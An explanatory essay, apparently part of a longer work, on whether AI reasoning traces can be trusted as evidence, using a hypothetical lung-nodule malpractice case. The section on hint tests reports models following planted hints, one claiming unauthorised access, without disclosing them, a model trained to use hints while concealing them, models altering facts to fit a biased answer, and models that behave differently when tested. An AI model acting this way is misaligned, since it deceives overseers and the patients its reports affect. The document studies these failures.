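A juror can learn from the excess influence that changing the insurance line alters the system's verdict more often than chance does, on about 32 more films in every 400. Sampling error on a test of this size is roughly 4 percentage points either way. The juror cannot learn from this figure which of the 48 changes were due to insurance, or whether insurance affected the report on the March film. To investigate the March film, the tester can run it a hundred times with each insurance status and compare how often the system recommends a scan.

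A juror can use the disclosure rate to judge how much it means when a trace leaves out a factor. In 42 of the 48 pairs where the verdict changed, the traces never mentioned insurance, so its absence from a trace is weak evidence that it played no part. The rate is rough, because chance probably accounts for about 16 of the 48 changes, and in those there was no influence to disclose. Even if all six mentions belong to the other 32 pairs, the rate rises only to about 19%. A mention also isn't always a disclosure, since a trace may copy out the patient's record without treating insurance as a reason. Researchers have to make the same distinction in hint tests, where they plant a cue in a question and check whether the trace discloses its influence.

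Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested whether insurance status changed the recommendations of three Chinese models. They varied the patient's insurance, income, education, sex and ethnicity in 32 combinations across 19 clinical cases, and ran each prompt 25 times on each model, for 45,600 answers in all. The models recommended sending insured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points less often than uninsured ones. The difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, and most of it came from one model, Qwen.

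However, changing the insurance status altered the ranking of the main diagnosis in only two cases, and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in recommendations for CT scans and other advanced imaging. A tester who had looked only at scans would have missed the effect on referrals. Liu and colleagues suggest that the referrals may reflect the financial risk that uninsured patients pose to Chinese hospitals, but their test cannot establish the reason.

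### How many verdicts would have changed anyway

Real systems can give different answers to the same case more often than the invented 4%. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested clinical agents, models that work through a case in stages from triage to prescribing. They ran one agent ten times on each of 16 written cases without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution over controlled drugs, for which the prompt contained no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

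Testers can reduce this variation by setting the software to always pick the most probable token. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this, three of the four models they ran on their own computer stopped giving conflicting answers across repeated runs. A model they accessed over the internet still gave conflicting answers in 22 of 960 comparisons.

Their analysis also shows how a real influence can hide behind a small excess. Let *p* be the chance that the system recommends a scan for a particular film when the record says "insured", and *q* the chance when it says "uninsured". The chance that one run of each version will produce different verdicts is:

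*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

The part in square brackets is how often identical reruns disagree, averaged over the two versions. Changing the insurance status adds only the square of its effect on the chance of a scan. If being uninsured lowers that chance from 60% to 50%, the two versions get different verdicts 50% of the time, compared with 49% for identical reruns. An excess near zero is therefore poor evidence that insurance makes no difference.

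The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose that in 40 of the tester's 48 pairs the uninsured patient loses the scan, and in 8 he gains one. If insurance had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in a million. This check can miss an influence that helps uninsured patients on some films and harms them on others, because the effects can cancel out.

Rerunning identical prompts may also be too lenient a comparison. Yang, Levy and colleagues point out in *Compared to What?* (2026) that any edit changes a prompt's wording as well as the fact in question. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing a sentence without changing its meaning did so 14.1% of the time.

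Yang and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study of how models respond to changes in a patient's gender and style of writing. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the effect was larger than rerunning the model alone would explain. In 12 of these, the effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase that changed a similar amount of text. They acknowledge that paraphrasing a medical case can subtly change its meaning, which would make their comparison too strict.

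The tester should therefore also make a harmless edit of similar length, perhaps to the appointment time. If that changed the verdict in 44 pairs, she would have little evidence that insurance in particular mattered. The defence might still use the result to challenge the system's reliability, since the appointment time should not affect a verdict about a tumour.

### Testing without trusting the trace

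The tester could have found the excess influence even if the system had given only a verdict, or if its traces had been gibberish. So the possibility of such tests is good evidence that the model can be checked, but much weaker evidence that its stated reasons can be. The only figure in her results about the traces counts against them.

A trace can still suggest what to test. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes a standard called self-faithfulness, under which changing a condition that a decision-maker calls pivotal should change the decision. For example, a patient turned away from a clinical trial because his cancer has not reached stage IV should become eligible if it does. Smoothing an irregular edge described as decisive in the AI report is a similar test. Unlike editing the trace, it shows whether the edge itself affects the decision.

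A cruder test replaces the entire image. *ModaLens* (2026) describes this test for models that receive both a medical image and a written report. The tester substitutes another patient's image and leaves the text unchanged. If the answers rarely change, the model is probably relying on the text, however vividly its trace describes the image. If they do change, the image affects the answers, but the model may still be using the wrong part of it.

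### What has to be in place

By the time of a trial, the vendor may have replaced the model that produced the report. Young and Matthews warn that companies can change the models they host without notice. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 400 requests to one hosted model, the service returned 48 different identifiers for the system behind it. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights and software.

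Testing the newer version is useful, but it cannot replace testing the old one. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran a fixed set of 500 emergency cases on OpenAI's GPT-5 and compared the results with those for the earlier GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for patients with certain LGBTQIA+ labels in every case, while GPT-4o had done so in roughly 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. Testing GPT-5 would therefore have misled someone who wanted to know how GPT-4o had treated a patient.

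Access is a greater obstacle than the price of computing. A patient who has only a printed report cannot test the model unless the vendor or hospital allows it or the law requires them to. Even a paying customer may not get all the data a tester wants. Yang and colleagues found that the most sensitive measures use the probabilities behind each answer, which can shift well before the verdict does, but closed models such as Claude do not provide them. The tester also needs several hundred suitable films and the skill to design and analyse the experiment, which are likely to cost far more than the runs.

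Someone must also think of the right fact to vary. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added 18 kinds of background information, one at a time, to the records of children arriving at an emergency department. In the model they had trained for the task, no statement about race changed the urgency rating in more than 5% of cases. Adding that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend changed it in 13%, usually to a less urgent level, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore arrival time. An audit that varied only race would have missed this effect, though part of it may come from adding any text at all, because a line about an ordinary weekday changed the rating in 7% of cases.

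Aljohani and colleagues also checked that the model had not passed simply by ignoring whatever they added. When they added that a child was having a seizure, the rating became more urgent in every case. The tester in the lawsuit could do something similar by adding an obvious tumour to a clear film. She would still miss the influence of a hospital label in the corner of the image if she never thought to cover it.

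Finally, the model has to behave in tests as it does in use. Testers can at least match the hospital's settings, which matters because Young and Matthews found such large differences between set-ups. It is harder to deal with models that can recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, as some can. The tester's method offers some protection, because each run contains one film and one record, and neither reveals that she will compare the run with another. But she has to use real films and the hospital's usual format, whereas many medical audits use short written cases that look little like a hospital's records.

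## The case for holding both to one standard

No court would make the radiologist undergo anything like the tester's 400-film experiment. Some philosophers think it is unfair to demand more of the machine than of the radiologist.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues gave this argument its best-known form in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They were responding to proposals such as a 2018 House of Lords committee report, which opposed deploying any AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless it can fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues replied that human decision-makers do not meet that standard either. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence, but nobody knows how her brain weighed them, and people often make up reasons afterwards. Appeals help only a little, because higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's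 view of whether a witness was credible.

Zerilli and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to work out what a fair standard would require. Someone can explain a chess computer's move by its circuits (the physical stance), by its program (the design stance), or by treating it as a player who wants to protect its queen (the intentional stance). People justify their decisions to each other in the third way. For example, Mary can explain that she stayed home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want similar explanations from machines. An insurer's software might tell a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night. Providing this explanation doesn't require examining the network's internal workings, and a tester can check it by changing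 the figure and running the software again.

They allow some exceptions to equal treatment. They think standards should rise with the stakes, and that regulators could reasonably demand more of machines that were far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. But they reject the argument that a machine needs to be more transparent because nobody can punish it. They argue that penalties exist to correct bad human motives, which a machine doesn't have. This argument is of little help in the lawsuit, because the company that sold the diagnostic system has motives of its own.

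*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) also rejects a double standard, but its reason is that opaque decisions threaten people's autonomy, whether a person or a program makes them. On this view, an applicant turned down for a job has the same claim to an explanation from a hiring committee as from a hiring program.

### What the opacity hides

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in three steps:

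1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

Hill disputes the second step. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque while one hides something much worse. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, so we know roughly what they can lead to. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill's extreme example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, something no human's hidden motives would lead to. A more ordinary worry is discrimination. Hill writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas AI may create new forms of racism and new ways of hiding it.

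The lawsuit offers a milder example. The defence lawyer knows to ask the radiologist about her fee and about hindsight, because experts are known to go wrong in these ways, but he has no similar experience with software and may not suspect that a label in the corner of the film could sway it. Hill's objection is a good reason to scrutinise machines more closely, but that need not mean asking them for fuller explanations. Hill himself points out that plausible reasons given afterwards could disguise what would otherwise alarm people. Running the system on a few thousand films may reveal strange behaviour better than asking it for another page of reasoning.

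The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard with two arguments. One concerns machines that malfunction, and their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading of the plane's angle, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. An investigator who stopped there would not learn what the engineers needed to know, that one faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft.

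Human bodies malfunction as well. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention people with a neurological disorder that makes them swear involuntarily, which we explain by the disorder and not by a wish to insult. However, software is usually far easier to inspect and change than a brain. They argue that this greater control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, so machines should meet a higher standard by default. They accept that the benefits of a powerful but opaque system could outweigh this default.

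Their other argument is that some machines have no reasons to report. They imagine an image classifier whose inputs *x*₁ to *x*₁₂₀₀ represent the colours of pixels, and which identifies dogs partly by computing:

*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅

The classifier may be accurate, but nobody can translate this quantity into a belief about dogs. Dennett lets us attribute beliefs to a machine only if doing so helps us predict what it will do. If attributing beliefs to the classifier doesn't help us predict its output, we can explain that output only by the classifier's design.

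A language model's trace consists of ordinary sentences about edges and nodules, but this avoids the problem only if those sentences help to predict the model's answers. Smoothing the edge on the film may show that they do not.

Both arguments are most useful to people who can repair or withdraw a system. A juror, who can do neither, has to decide whether the first doctor missed something, and an account of how the software works may not help him much with that.

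### Judging a reason without its history

Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu (2026) argue that people who ask for transparent algorithms should ask for justifiable ones instead, meaning algorithms that can help someone understand why a decision is correct. They imagine a system in which one part makes a recommendation and another writes an argument for it. The argument does not have to match how the first part arrived at its recommendation.

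In their main example, a man called Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would take away his enjoyment of food, and he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The algorithm recommends palliative care, partly because Dave's ethnicity correlates with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects. Learning how chemotherapy would affect his meals would help Dave decide, whereas learning that his ethnicity influenced the recommendation would not. The information about meals would also show Susan that she had overlooked something in her own notes.

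In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) compare this with an appeals court. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not investigate whether the trial judge secretly favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. They also note that patients trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions that review them, although scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. But they doubt that software should write the justifications, because they think people should make the moral judgments involved.

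Babic and colleagues allow an exception to their legal comparison, since an appeal judge would certainly care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Another of their examples gives a reason to examine how a decision was made. They describe an algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it marks patients down for driving a red sports car, and they use it to show that understanding an algorithm can destroy trust in it. But someone who saw only a respectable argument for each patient's place in the queue might never discover that the algorithm penalized some patients for their cars.

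Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss a similar difficulty. A bank's algorithm rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and the stated reason is that his score is below 720. It typically rejects comparable white applicants only if they score below about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each rejection looks justified by itself. Muralidharan and Savulescu propose auditing the bank's stated reasons for consistency, which they say does not require looking inside the algorithm. They are probably right, but the auditors would have to compare many decisions from the same source, because Sam's rejection letter alone does not reveal the problem.

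They also expect written justifications to help people catch mistakes, because an argument for a wrong answer is likely to contain a false fact or a bad inference. But in their account, an expert in the subject catches the mistake. Susan could do this, but most jurors don't know enough about the subject.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes check an argument without being an expert or trusting one. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, a person or an AI system writes the theorem as a precise statement and then the proof as code. A program called the kernel checks that each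 step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of the author's honesty, training or motives.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions only 10 summaries of the model's reasoning for the whole collection. If a theorem has a complete formal proof, a reader can check whether it is true by running the code, without the summary. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

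Someone still has to check that the code proves what the paper announces. Suppose a paper announces that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its code proves this only for numbers up to a million. Lean will correctly accept the proof of the weaker claim. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), the OpenAI collection has 290 theorems with Lean code, and in an estimated 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture.

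The checker can also have faults. Xena mentions an earlier soundness bug in Lean, meaning one that could let it accept an invalid proof, and recommends testing AI-generated code before relying on it. The reader therefore has to trust the kernel and the wording of the theorem, but this takes much less trust than accepting every step of a long argument or relying on its author.

Proofs also differ from expert opinions in that nothing learned later can make a valid proof invalid. The number of other problems OpenAI's model failed to solve has no bearing on whether its proof is valid. A medical argument, however, can be undermined by a new fact. The AI report may describe the nodule accurately, but its case for a CT scan would be much weaker if an older film showed that the nodule had not changed in ten years. A lawyer could also run the diagnostic system fifty times and show the jury only the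 one report that found a nodule, which would mislead them even if every sentence in it were true.

### Relying on people who know more

Expert opinions rarely come with proof, and outsiders usually lack the knowledge to assess the reasons experts give. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. If a patient has good reason to think that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reason to believe it. If she insisted on working it out herself, her conclusion would be less reliable than the doctor's.

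Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper on the lifetime of certain short-lived particles. It had 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the experiment alone. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a similar "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. About a hundred mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, in a proof that runs to thousands of journal pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have now translated it into 43.1 million lines of code that Lean's kernel has checked, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. They found an issue in one published argument and had to work around it.

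Hardwig's argument leaves the juror to decide whose reasons are good when two experts disagree. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) identifies five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Only the arguments are reasons for the conclusion itself. The other four are evidence about the source, which a juror who considered only justification would have to ignore.

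Even an expert's arguments often help a novice only indirectly. A juror may not know whether an irregular edge suggests cancer, but he can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding them. Goldman thought this could be a sign of greater expertise, though he recognised that a quick, smooth reply may only show that the speaker is practised. Answering objections is an even weaker sign of expertise in a language model, which can generate a fluent reply to almost any objection and, if asked, an equally fluent argument for the other side.

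Agreement counts only to the extent that the experts reached their opinions independently. Suppose a juror initially thinks the nodule's edge is as likely to be irregular as smooth. Suppose also that a radiologist reports an irregular edge in 80% of cases where there is one and 10% of cases where there isn't. (These figures are invented.) Her report is eight times as likely if the edge really is irregular, so the juror should now give odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. A second radiologist who is equally accurate and entirely independent would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or more than 98%. But if the second always repeats what the first reports, then:

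P(second reports irregular | first does, edge irregular) / P(second reports irregular | first does, edge smooth) = 1/1 = 1

The odds stay at 8 to 1, however many such followers the lawyer calls. Goldman called a follower of this kind a non-discriminating reflector.

A hundred runs of the same model are worth far less than a hundred independent opinions, because they share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. Two different models may have learned from much of the same data, just as two radiologists may have learned from the same textbook. With models, at least, a tester can measure the overlap by counting how often both misread the same films.

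Goldman's third kind of evidence includes formal credentials. The radiologist has a licence and specialist training, and the judge has decided that she is qualified to testify. A regulator or an independent laboratory can appraise a diagnostic system too. But the appraisal covers only one version of the model, and a vendor can replace that version faster than a radiologist usually changes.

A juror can learn about the radiologist's interests fairly easily, since her report has to disclose her fee and her recent cases. He also has reason to suspect that she leans towards the side that hired her, as many of the forensic experts in Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment did. The model receives no fee, but the company that sells it may prefer it to find too many nodules rather than too few, and the lawyer who uses it chooses the prompt and decides which report to show. Neither interest has to appear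 in the trace, so the jury would need the prompt, the settings and a list of all the runs.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Only an astronomer can work out when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether the prediction was right. The model has a clear advantage here, because a tester can run it on thousands of old films for which doctors later established whether the patient had cancer, provided those films were not in its training data. The radiologist rarely has a comparable record. Her list of cases gives the lawsuits in which she testified, but not how often she was right. A good score on old films would still be only an average, though, and the model might have misread the March film.

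### When the source matters

Outsiders can settle some questions without knowing anything about the source. Anyone can add up the sides of a triangle or look up whether a guideline recommends a CT scan for a nodule of a certain size. A mathematician can run a Lean proof and read the statement it proves. Dave can consider what the software has told him about food without knowing how it works, because he knows best how much food matters to him.

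The radiologist's main reason is different, because "the edge is irregular" reports something she saw. Jurors who cannot see it for themselves have to treat her rather like a measuring instrument and ask how likely she would have been to report the same thing if the edge had been smooth. That depends on what caused her report. Suppose she has heard where the tumour later appeared, and this leads her to report an irregular edge in 95% of cases where the edge is irregular and 60% of cases where it is smooth. Her report is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the edge is irregular as if it is smooth. The juror who began at even odds should end up about 61% confident that the edge is irregular, instead of 89%, although she has given the same reason.

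The same calculation applies to the AI report if the film's file was named "missed nodule". So we can judge both sources by one standard, how much their reports should change a juror's mind, even though the evidence for meeting it differs. Someone outside the case could mix the March film with fifty others and give the set to several radiologists who know nothing about the lawsuit, much as the guidelines in *Adams v. LabCorp* recommended for smear slides. The same person could run the diagnostic system on the set with neutral file names. If most of the radiologists missed the nodule, the jury would have good reason to doubt that the first doctor was careless, however well the paid expert and the AI report describe the nodule's edge.

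## Do models' stated reasons match what drove the answer?

If the file name "missed nodule" led the diagnostic system to report an irregular edge, a juror should give the report much less weight. But the juror can learn this from the trace only if the file name is mentioned there. Hint tests measure how often influences like this are mentioned in traces. The researchers plant the influence themselves, so they know what the trace should contain.

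### Planting a hint

Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions and follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many traces from those cases disclose the hint as a reason for the answer. Another model usually does the reading.

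Dividing that count by the number of switches gives a disclosure rate, like the one the tester in the lawsuit calculated for insurance status. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Barez and colleagues report that, in that study, reordering the options could change models' answers in up to 36% of cases, and that the explanations justified the chosen option without mentioning the order.

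As in the insurance test, some switches happen by chance, and counting them makes the rate too low. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) corrects for this by assuming that chance switches land equally often on each of the other options.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. After the researchers add hints, it switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 40. That makes 20 for each remaining option, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. If 63 traces disclose the hint, then:

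Uncorrected rate = 63/200 = 31.5%

Corrected rate = 63/(200 − 40/2) = 63/180 = 35%

The corrected rate is *d*/(*s* − *o*/(*n* − 2)), where *n* is the number of options, *s* is the number of switches to the hinted option, *o* is the number of switches to other options, and *d* is the number of disclosures.

The correction is too small when the hint points to the right answer, because a capable model may find that answer by itself on a second attempt. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If 60 of the 200 switches in the invented example happened this way, the true rate would be 63/140, or 45%. *CRoS* (2026) largely avoids the problem by planting wrong hints on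 open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help, so the model is very unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before they answer. Averaged across the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its traces 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. One hint was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer. For hints of this more worrying kind, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity does not explain the omissions.

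In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it disclosed the hint in its trace less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model gets a medical question about what increases cancer risk, with a hint that the answer is fish. It writes a long argument for fish and does not mention the hint. Training the model to make better use of its trace on hard mathematics and coding problems made it disclose hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

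Traces can also leave out influences that nobody planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 7,400 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without its extended thinking, gave contradictory answers with a consistent lean towards yes or no on 16.3% of the pairs, and R1 did so on 5.3%. Between the two traces, the model had often changed a fact, such as a film's release date, to suit the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think the lean usually came before the reasoning, but allow that a question's wording may simply affect which facts a model recalls.

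### Higher scores and disputed readings

More recent tests have found much more disclosure. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models followed a written hint in 10,276 cases and disclosed it in their traces in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not consistently higher for larger models.

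The disclosure rate also varied with the kind of hint. Traces disclosed the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the option the model had chosen in an earlier conversation.

R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and that the model reading the traces may have applied a looser standard. Young also used only wrong hints, while the Anthropic study used both right and wrong ones.

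In August 2026, a researcher repeated Anthropic's hint test on thirty models. People designed the experiments, and an automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried them out. Anthropic had stated in safety reports that its newer models rarely used such hints, which made the tests uninformative. In the replication, every model still followed hints, although the newer Claude models did so less than the older ones. Models generally followed wrong hints less than right ones.

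All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may arise because a trace that follows a right hint can also contain a sound argument for the answer, which makes it unclear whether the hint was a reason. The gap shrank to about 21 points when the researcher counted any mention of the hint. It shrank to 19 when he left out questions that the models sometimes got right unaided, but it did not disappear for any model.

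This is a problem for the lawsuit because hints from hindsight are usually correct. The patient did have a lung tumour, so a file name that reveals it points to the right answer. If the result carries over to medical images, the trace is less likely to mention the file name in this case than in one where the name misleads the system.

In the replication, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had found, and its traces appeared to disclose the hints far more often. Part of the second difference seems to come from which model judged the traces. R1's disclosure rate was close to the published one when the judge was Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study, but much higher when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same traces.

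One trace from R1 shows why judging models disagree. The question concerned a buyer who wanted to enforce an oral price of $100,000 after signing a contract for $110,000. In its trace, R1 worked through the legal rule that makes the written price binding. It also mentioned that a planted line of data "confirms" the answer. Claude 3 Opus counted this mention as disclosing a reason for the answer, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument would have led to the same answer without the planted line.

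A test can count any mention of the hint, or only traces in which the answer appears to depend on it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces. A search for telltale phrases gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three models also read the traces the search had missed, and was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

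The methods differed most on the professor's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of those traces as disclosing it, and Sonnet counted 53.9%. The two agreed on 56.5% of the individual traces, but two readers with those overall rates would agree on 53.7% by chance alone. Statisticians express this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

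A disclosure rate therefore means little without knowing the rule used to calculate it. The wide disagreement also makes the original 25% and 39% poor estimates of how often today's models disclose hints, though none of these studies found a model that always discloses them.

A trace may also disclose a hint that the final answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched traces and final answers separately for words associated with the hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any. Keyword searches are crude, since a trace can contain a word like "source" for other reasons, but the difference is large. Some services show users only the final answer and a summary of the trace. Someone who reads only the answer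 may miss most of the disclosures.

### Deleting a step

Researchers can also test whether the reasons in a trace affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered models' written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. They were looking partly for post-hoc reasoning, which a model generates when the answer is already settled, so changing it makes no difference to the answer. The effect varied considerably between tasks, and they treated each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure rather than as proof that a trace was faithful.

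*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. Across 486 medical questions, deleting any one sentence of a Claude Opus model's reasoning changed the answer less than 2% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a 61-year-old man has mottled skin on his feet and kidney damage two weeks after a heart procedure. The reasoning also cites a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, and concludes that cholesterol crystals have blocked his small blood vessels. The deletion results give reason to doubt that the blood count helped to settle the diagnosis, though a doctor might suppose it did.

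They also gave the model each sentence by itself to see whether it was enough to produce the answer. Their score combines the two results:

Score = share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer × (1 − share that produce the answer alone)

When judging whether film reviews were positive, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.883 × (1 − 0.016) ≈ 0.87. GPT-5.4 scored 0.001 × (1 − 0.982), or almost zero, because almost any sentence of its reasoning was enough by itself and almost none was needed.

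A model can depend on writing out its reasoning without depending on any particular step. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason in steps, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that users may be able to trust such a model's answers but not its explanations. When they told another model to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share that mattered rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

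A model that relied on its stated steps can also score low on this test if those steps are redundant. A doctor who sees four separate signs of cancer would probably make the same diagnosis with three. Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest that redundancy affects the scores. When a review contained conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, deleting a step changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time for three models whose steps otherwise had little effect. Even o4-mini, whose steps usually mattered on other tasks, scored only 24% for necessary steps on medical questions, although it answered all of them correctly.

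After the researchers delete a step, the model can also work it out again from the original question. If someone deletes the sentence about the irregular edge and the AI report still recommends a CT scan, the edge may have affected the recommendation through the image. The deletion shows only that the sentence was not essential, which gives a juror reason not to treat it as decisive, however prominently it appears in the report.

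### Defining a faithful trace

A test built around a hint or a deleted sentence checks for one kind of failure. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general definition of faithfulness. Let *P* be the prompt, including the film and the patient's record, *C* the trace, and *A* the answer. They require a faithful trace to have three properties.

**Sufficiency** means that the trace settles the answer:

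*H*(*A* | *C*) is low

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a reader of the trace still thinks a scan and no scan are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If the reader now thinks a scan is 99% likely, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

**Completeness** means that the prompt tells a reader nothing more about the answer once he has read the trace:

*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) = *H*(*A* | *C*) − *H*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ≈ 0

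*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the prompt would reduce the remaining uncertainty. A hint violates this condition if it changes the answer but not the trace.

**Necessity** means that the answer depends causally on the trace, so changing *C* while holding *P* fixed changes *A*. Establishing this requires an experiment, not just reading the trace.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. If a model settles on a diagnosis and then generates a textbook argument for it, the argument may be sufficient, since a reader can predict the diagnosis from it, but not necessary. A trace can also be necessary and still leave out something important.

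A trace can meet the "≈ 0" in the completeness condition even when a factor it leaves out has a substantial effect on the answer. In an invented example, the system recommends a scan for 90% of insured patients and 70% of uninsured ones, given the same trace, and the two groups are equally large. A reader who knows only the trace expects a scan 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Learning the patient's insurance status reduces this to an average of 0.68 bits. The difference is only about 0.05 bits, but an uninsured patient is three times as likely to go without a scan as an insured one.

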